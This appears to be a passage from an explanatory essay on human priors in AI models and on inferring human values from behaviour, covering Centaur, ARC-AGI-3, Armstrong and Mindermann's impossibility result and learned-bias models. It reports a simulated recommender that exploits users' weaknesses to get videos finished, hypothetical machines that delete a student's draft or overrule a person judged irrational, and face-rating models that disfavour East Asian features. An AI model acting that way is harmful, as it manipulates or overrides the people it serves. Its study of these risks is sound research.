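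Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model by training a *probe*, a small program that learns to tell possible videos from impossible ones using only the model's internal activity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports results from such probes on models that generate video and models that only analyse it. On IntPhys 2, the probes were right about 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of violation. So some of these models contain information about whether an event is possible, though not much. But a probe learns from labelled examples, and it may find information that the model never uses.

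### Centaur and its critics

A model could learn directly from what people do, without anyone first working out what they know. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur in Nature. They compiled text records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then used these records to train Llama, a language model from Meta, a little further. Given the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the next choice.

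Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. On average, it assigned a probability of roughly 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the experiments. For example, it was trained on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and still predicted people's choices well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships.

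Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues called Centaur "a model without a theory". People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur repeated as many as 256. A theory that people forget digits because their short-term memory is small predicts that they will fail at 256. In a test of reaction speed, Centaur gave response times of a millisecond, which no human could manage. It had evidently learned to predict behaviour in many experiments without acquiring the limits that produce that behaviour.

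Centaur may not need to understand a task to predict people's choices in it. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in several experiments with a command to always answer "J". A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. One possible reason is that its input includes each participant's earlier choices, and people tend to repeat themselves. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur was less convincing when it simulated whole experiments without a real person's choices to follow.

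Binz and colleagues can reply that prediction is useful even without an explanation. They used Centaur to find predictable choices that a simpler theory got wrong, then improved the theory to account for them. This is a sensible use because people can read and test the improved theory.

Centaur leaves most of the work of recovering priors undone, though. A network trained on the driver's record could predict exactly when she brakes without distinguishing her estimate of the danger from her fear of it. That would be good enough on her usual roads. But if someone convinced her that the street was closed to children, predicting whether she would still brake there would require knowing whether her estimate or her fear had been making her brake.

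### Chollet's advice and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

In 2019 Chollet recommended that developers of general AI systems hard-code the principles of core knowledge, because he thought a fair test should give people and machines the same priors. ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games without instructions, is a good way to check this advice because its games are meant to require little prior knowledge beyond these principles.

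The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the test on unpublished games. When it released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

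These are general-purpose models that learn mainly from data, and nobody has reported that their developers wrote rules about objects into them. If they didn't, hard-coding core knowledge is not necessary for playing such games well, and the advice to do so was much less convincing in September than in March.

But Chollet doesn't count skill alone as intelligence, because practice can make up for missing priors. Outsiders can't check how many similar games OpenAI's model practised on. The scores are therefore evidence only that skill doesn't require hard-coded priors. They don't show whether hard-coding would have let a model learn from far less data, which was the oldest reason for wanting human priors in machines.

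The scores also don't show that the models know what people know in the same way. In the think-aloud study of the public games, for instance, the agents described the rules much more precisely than people did.

The 37-point gap between the two harnesses suggests that a score can understate what a model knows. The foundation tested the same model on the same day. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a game, while the Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The Standard score is a fair way to compare models, which is how the foundation uses it, but the higher score is a better guide to whether a model understands the games, as long as the features contain no hints about them. A player wouldn't learn what a key is for from better record-keeping alone, so Astra's lower score probably reflects difficulty in using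 what it knew. The models that scored below 1% in March may also have known more than their scores showed.

### Sampling a model's priors

Test scores mainly measure whether a model's answers are correct, but human priors can be wrong. To find out what models assume, some researchers have given them the same tasks that psychologists give people.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used iterated learning on GPT-4, then a leading model. They asked it about life spans, film earnings, pharaohs' reigns and other topics from the experiments with people. For each topic, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds.

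In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. Each estimate set the probability of heads for the next ten simulated flips. The estimates drifted towards 0 and 1, as if GPT-4 expected each coin to land almost always on the same side. People's estimates drift in the same way. If asked directly, both GPT-4 and people would presumably say that most coins are fair.

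The researchers had only published pictures of the human results for this task and for one about causes, so they judged the match with people by eye. They also checked whether the recovered priors predicted GPT-4's other judgements about how strongly a protein affects a gene. For proteins that switch a gene on, the correlation was 0.86, barely better than the 0.85 from assuming that every strength is equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the recovered priors gave a higher correlation than that assumption (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error.

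The method assumes that GPT-4 answers by sampling from a posterior. The researchers used a setting that makes it choose words at random according to its own probabilities, which is similar to sampling from a posterior but not necessarily the same. GPT-4's training data presumably also included a good deal about how long people live and how much films earn. If its answers match people's on those topics, that shows it has the knowledge, but not that its answers would reflect people's assumptions about something nobody had written about.

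Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) extended the approach to pictures in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL in more than 2.5 million trials. A picture generator had ten sliders for each subject. For faces, one slider added glasses and another added a smile. In each trial, the model received two pictures that differed on one slider and chose the one that looked, for example, more trustworthy. The chosen picture became the starting point for the next trial, which changed another slider.

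As in the giraffe experiment, the chain samples a model's representation of a trustworthy face, not its estimate of how common such faces are. Each slider runs from 0 to 1, and a median of 0.5 means no preference. Across the four models, glasses were the strongest sign of intelligence, seriousness and hard work, and smiling was the strongest sign of being fun or trustworthy. More worryingly, all four models tended to choose lower settings of a slider labelled "East Asian" when selecting attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking faces. Gemini's median for attractiveness was 0.16.

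The researchers also had the models rate single pictures from 1 to 10, and choose between pairs from a fixed set in which only one slider varied at a time. Both of these more direct methods gave priors closer to no preference than the chains did. They differed most from the chains' results where the sliders interacted, for instance if glasses look trustworthy only on a smiling face. A chain can find such combinations because all the sliders change as it runs. But the researchers acknowledge that a stronger preference isn't necessarily more accurate, so the chains may have exaggerated some of these priors instead of uncovering them.

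Gemini had the most extreme preferences, but its results are less believable than those for Claude and GPT-5.4. In some tasks it rarely accepted a new picture, and many of its chains hadn't settled on a stable answer, while the other two models' chains settled much better. As with people in MCMCP, what looks like a strong preference may be a mild one that Gemini follows very consistently.

The slider labels are also uncertain, because other AI models produced them. For the "East Asian" slider, the next best labels were "bloodshot eyes" and "freckled skin". A model that avoided high settings on this slider might have been responding to red eyes rather than ethnicity. To find out, someone would have to change only a face's apparent ethnicity, much as the video-game researchers changed one clue at a time.

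Cherep and colleagues checked that Qwen's chains found the expected colours for words such as "lemon" and "lavender", but made no other comparison with people. Their results therefore don't show whether the models have absorbed human stereotypes or formed their own. The same sliders would work with human judges, so the obvious next experiment is to run the chains with people.

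## Inferring human values when the biases are also unknown

A machine that had absorbed every human assumption would still have to work out what a particular person wants. It could ask her, but people often misreport why they chose something, and some judge by moral principles that they can't state. Inferring her wishes from her actions is also hard, because her actions depend on her beliefs as well as her values, so nobody can tell from the driver's braking whether she is pessimistic or careful. Her actions also depend on how well she pursues her aims, and no one has a full account of how people fall short of theirs.

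### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* specifies how much reward each action earns in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. An engineer may prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a goal carries over to new situations. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine that sees someone avoid spinach at home and can predict what she will order in a restaurant.

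As with any Bayesian inference, the machine needs a likelihood, which here is the probability that a person with a given reward function would act as she did. Researchers usually assume *Boltzmann rationality*, meaning that people tend to choose better actions but make random errors:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha\,Q(s,a)}$$

*Q(s, a)* is the total reward the person can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and α measures how reliably she picks the better action. If α is 1 and two actions have *Q* values of 2 and 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time.

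Many human errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A machine that allows only for random errors can't tell that he underestimated the work. A machine that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it assumes he overvalues immediate pleasures, it may conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

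In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found plausible conditions under which the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, so an imperfect model can be good enough when those conditions hold.

### One behaviour, three sets of values

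*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a machine could infer about people's preferences if it assumed nothing about how rational they are. It explains behaviour using a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into actions. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

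Suppose Rosa takes an umbrella when rain is forecast and leaves it at home otherwise. The table gives three accounts of her behavior, using invented numbers.

| Account of Rosa | Rain: value of taking it / leaving it | Dry: value of taking it / leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the option she values most |
| Anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the option she values least |
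| Habit-bound | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever she values |

The rational, anti-rational and habit-bound accounts all predict exactly what Rosa does. But a helpful machine acting on the rational account would hand her the umbrella on a wet morning, while one acting on the anti-rational account would hide it. If she is habit-bound, what the machine does makes no difference to her.

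Watching Rosa for longer won't help, because we can extend each account to fit whatever she does next. Asking her won't settle the question either, since her answer is one more action to explain. An anti-rational Rosa would say that she likes to stay dry, because that answer would serve her worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any behaviour is compatible with any values, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. They also use an earlier theorem to show that whatever a machine does for someone whose values it doesn't know, she might have values for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

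### Why the simplest account is no better

The obvious reply is that an anti-rational Rosa is absurd and that we should prefer simpler explanations. This works for the lamp across the street, since someone who prefers simple patterns has a reason to expect it to be lit tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't work for values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, and argue as follows:

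1. Every account that fits must reproduce Rosa's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. The habit-bound account is that program with a reward of zero added. Another very short account makes her perfectly rational and gives her a reward for doing whatever she in fact does.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner turns any account into its opposite. A sensible account of Rosa and its exact reverse are therefore about equally long.

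A sensible account probably needs to be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how far Rosa falls short of her aims in each situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of every such effect. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, but people disagree about this both within and between cultures, and sometimes change their own answers.

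The three numbered steps hold for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. The claim that the sensible account is longer is only a conjecture, but the argument changes little if it is false, because the sensible account would then only tie with the absurd ones in length.

To get further, a machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving reasonably. Observation alone can't supply these. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem too obvious to state, and Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too complex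 to write by hand. Cyc's staff had the same difficulty with electric razors, but they found out when Cyc drew a silly conclusion. A machine with the wrong normative assumptions could still predict everything Rosa does, so its predictions wouldn't reveal the error.

Looking inside a person's head might help us infer what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and stays in the game against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, we could read which calculation she had made, but we would have to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" represented that probability. Nobody knows how to read such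 labels in a brain.

### Assuming particular biases

Many researchers supply the missing assumptions by building a few known biases into their models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a way of overvaluing whatever is available now. In its model, a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1, a person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values them at $100 and $55, so she takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, she valued them at about $3.23 and $3.44, so she planned to wait for the $110.

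In the main example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. The model infers that she set out for the café and didn't foresee the temptation, and that she values the café more than the doughnut, but not by much, because she gave in. Another woman takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as if she knew she would give in if she passed it.

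In another case, the person ends up at the doughnut shop on two walks out of three. A model without hyperbolic discounting implies that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. That is not much better than even, but it reverses the conclusion one would draw from counting her choices.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two women's routes. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. They had already seen walks suggesting a preference for the café, which made temptation a natural explanation. The walkers were only figures on a grid, so the experiment could test whether the model's inferences match people's, but not whether they correctly identify what someone wants. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, though, agreement with human judgement may be the best test there is.

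A biased person's values can be easier to infer than a rational person's, if the bias is modelled accurately. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a choice between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

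This approach works only for biases that someone has thought of. Evans and colleagues could add temptation and false beliefs because psychologists had already described them, but psychologists have probably not found every bias.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such a list by training a neural network to imitate the planner. They used six kinds of simulated people in random mazes with rewards in seven squares. One kind planned perfectly, and the other five each had a bias, such as overconfidence or ignoring distant rewards. Each kind came in two versions, with and without random errors.

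The table shows how much of the possible reward a program collected when it acted on the values it had inferred. Each figure is an average over the six kinds of person.

| What the program assumed about people | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Nothing at first; it learned their planning from mazes where it knew their values | 87% | 92% |
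| They plan almost perfectly; it then adjusted this to fit their behaviour | 87% | 86% |
| Nothing; it learned planning and values together | 3% | 3% |
| They plan perfectly, with an exact calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

Learning people's biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But without either known values or a starting assumption that people are nearly rational, the inferred values were almost worthless, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

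The program that made no such assumption was nevertheless the best at predicting what people would do in mazes with new walls. It predicted about 72% of the moves of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the next best program. It had presumably learned to imitate them without using the reward function much, as in the habit-bound account of Rosa. So a machine can be good at predicting people, as Centaur is, without having learned what they want.

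Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of their method, which learns people's biases, was much smaller than the harm done by replacing an exact calculation with a neural network, which plans only approximately. Their figures support this for people who make no random errors. For people who do, the exact calculation did far worse than the trained networks because it wrongly assumed perfect planning.

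The method also assumes that a person has the same biases in every task. This was true of the simulated people, but a real person may be overconfident about deadlines and timid about money. Starting with someone's known values in some tasks also assumes part of the answer, since somebody has to decide what those values are.

### Inferring concepts together with values

Some apparent irrationality comes from how a person sees her situation. Rane and colleagues imagine a woman who would much rather buy coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

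Rane and colleagues' program therefore infers two things at once, the person's reward function *R* and her simplified picture of the world, written *T̃*:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

The test used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the obstacles had pale squares, called notches, that a person could walk through if she noticed them. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred pink but didn't notice the notches. She could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. A standard program, built on the assumption that she saw everything, gave a high probability that she preferred yellow. The program that also inferred how she pictured the maze gave the correct answer, pink.

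It could do so because the mazes differed. In the maze where she could reach both goals without using a notch, she chose pink, and her ignorance explained the other two paths. Changing which actions are possible can therefore help distinguish a belief from a value, much as adding known blur helps distinguish a prior from noise.

When 100 people saw the same paths, 70% worked out the person's preference in the hardest case, and 98% or 99% did in the other three. But the instructions had told them that notches are hard to see, that people may overlook them, and that everyone goes to the goal they prefer if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason with such assumptions when given them, but not that they would have thought of them on their own.

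Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much harm such a misunderstanding can do. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit is much higher when distant rewards matter more. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook, whereas they had to consider only notches.

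### What psychology could supply

If we can't get the normative assumptions from behaviour, psychology is an obvious place to look for them. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made a related argument in their 2019 article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They considered machines that learn values by asking people questions, and worried that biases and ignorance would distort the answers. One remedy is to have two AI systems debate a question while a person judges. This depends on human judges tending to favour the honest side, which Irving and Askell proposed testing with human debaters before machines could debate well enough.

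Such experiments don't require a complete theory of human bias, because they measure only whether the procedure leads people to good answers. They are easiest to score on questions of fact, though, because researchers have no set of correct values to check a judge's values against.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, wanted to use psychology to set a machine's prior over human values. They divided these values into those shared with other mammals, those added by human thought, and those added by thousands of years of culture. For the mammalian part, they used the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A machine that began with these would need fewer examples to learn the rest, and so would make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. For instance, a household robot that knew dog meat was nutritious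 would be less likely to cook the family dog if it also expected people to care for the animals they live with.

However, a list of emotions doesn't separate values from biases. A smoker's craving and her wish to quit may both involve the seeking system, so a machine would need more than the list to determine which one to help with. Rage is also on the list, but people often regret what they do in a rage.

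In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron noted that some researchers trace emotions to programs that evolution has preserved, while others think people mostly construct them through social inference. They therefore proposed identifying the findings about human values on which most others depend, and trying to replicate those before anyone builds them into a machine. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), they reported that they had begun collecting suggestions for studies to repeat.

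Their caution looks wise given the earlier finding that babies prefer helpers. That preference would have been an obvious candidate for an innate human value, but it did not appear when 37 laboratories looked for it. Replication can establish only what people do and feel, though, so someone still has to decide which of those feelings a machine should serve.

### If wanting is a kind of expecting

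All these methods treat beliefs and values as separate, but they may not be. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of *active inference*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and people act to make the predictions come true. On this view, a hungry person eats because her brain predicts a full stomach and the signals from her body don't match. Her wish for food is then an unconscious expectation that she fulfils instead of revising.

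Inverse reinforcement learning would then depend on a division between beliefs and wishes that doesn't exist in the mind. Suppose a student is so sure he will fail an exam that he stops studying, and fails. A machine would have to record his expectation either as a belief that he will fail or as a wish to fail, and neither seems right. He may also have many competing expectations, such as one about rest and another about his standing among his friends. His behaviour would result from that competition and might not fit any single reward function.

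This argument is speculative. Some versions of active inference reproduce ordinary reward-seeking exactly, so the theory alone doesn't prove that values are harder to infer. It also doesn't easily explain curiosity, since people often seek out surprises. But even in standard decision theory, values can be hard to infer because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices, as they do for the driver.

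### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong object to teaching machines about human biases. They argue that a machine that knows only people's weaknesses has to exploit them to get something from them, while one that knows what people value can offer them something they value in return. They therefore think it is safer for machines to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce the values from behaviour.

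They illustrated this with a simulated program that recommends one video a day, out of 1,000, and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video differs from the user's real preferences by some distance Δ_R, and from the tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers, by some distance Δ_p. The probability that she finishes it is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

while its value to her is 10 − 100Δ_R², where 0 is the value of doing something else. Suppose one video suits her perfectly but uses few of the tricks that work on her, so that Δ_R² is 0 and Δ_p² is 0.5. She has a 61% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 10 to her. Another video suits her less well but uses exactly the right tricks, so that Δ_R² is 0.2 and Δ_p² is 0. Her chance of finishing it is 82%, and it is worth −10. The program recommends the second video.

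Averaged over 150 simulated users, a program that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to watch about 77% of its videos to the end, with an average value to the user of about −2.4. A program that started with only the preferences did less harm at first, and one that started with only the weaknesses did more. But both kept learning from what users watched and moved towards the same harmful result.

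If a machine can learn people's weaknesses by watching them, withholding that knowledge only delays the harm. It is also unclear how a machine could learn values directly, since Armstrong's own earlier result implies that it can't infer them from behaviour without assumptions about how people make mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong would supply normative assumptions instead, but these must describe at least some human irrationality to separate a craving from a value.

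A machine can be dangerous even when it is trying to maximise a person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the person is irrational, the machine could often get her more reward by taking decisions away from her. The more it knew about her biases, the more often it would have reason to overrule her, and if its account of her biases were wrong, it would overrule her when she was right.

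The program's goal made the most difference in the video simulation. A program that always chose the video closest to users' preferences gave them an average value of about 3. But they finished only about 46% of its videos, so a company that earned money from completed views would have a reason to use the harmful program instead.
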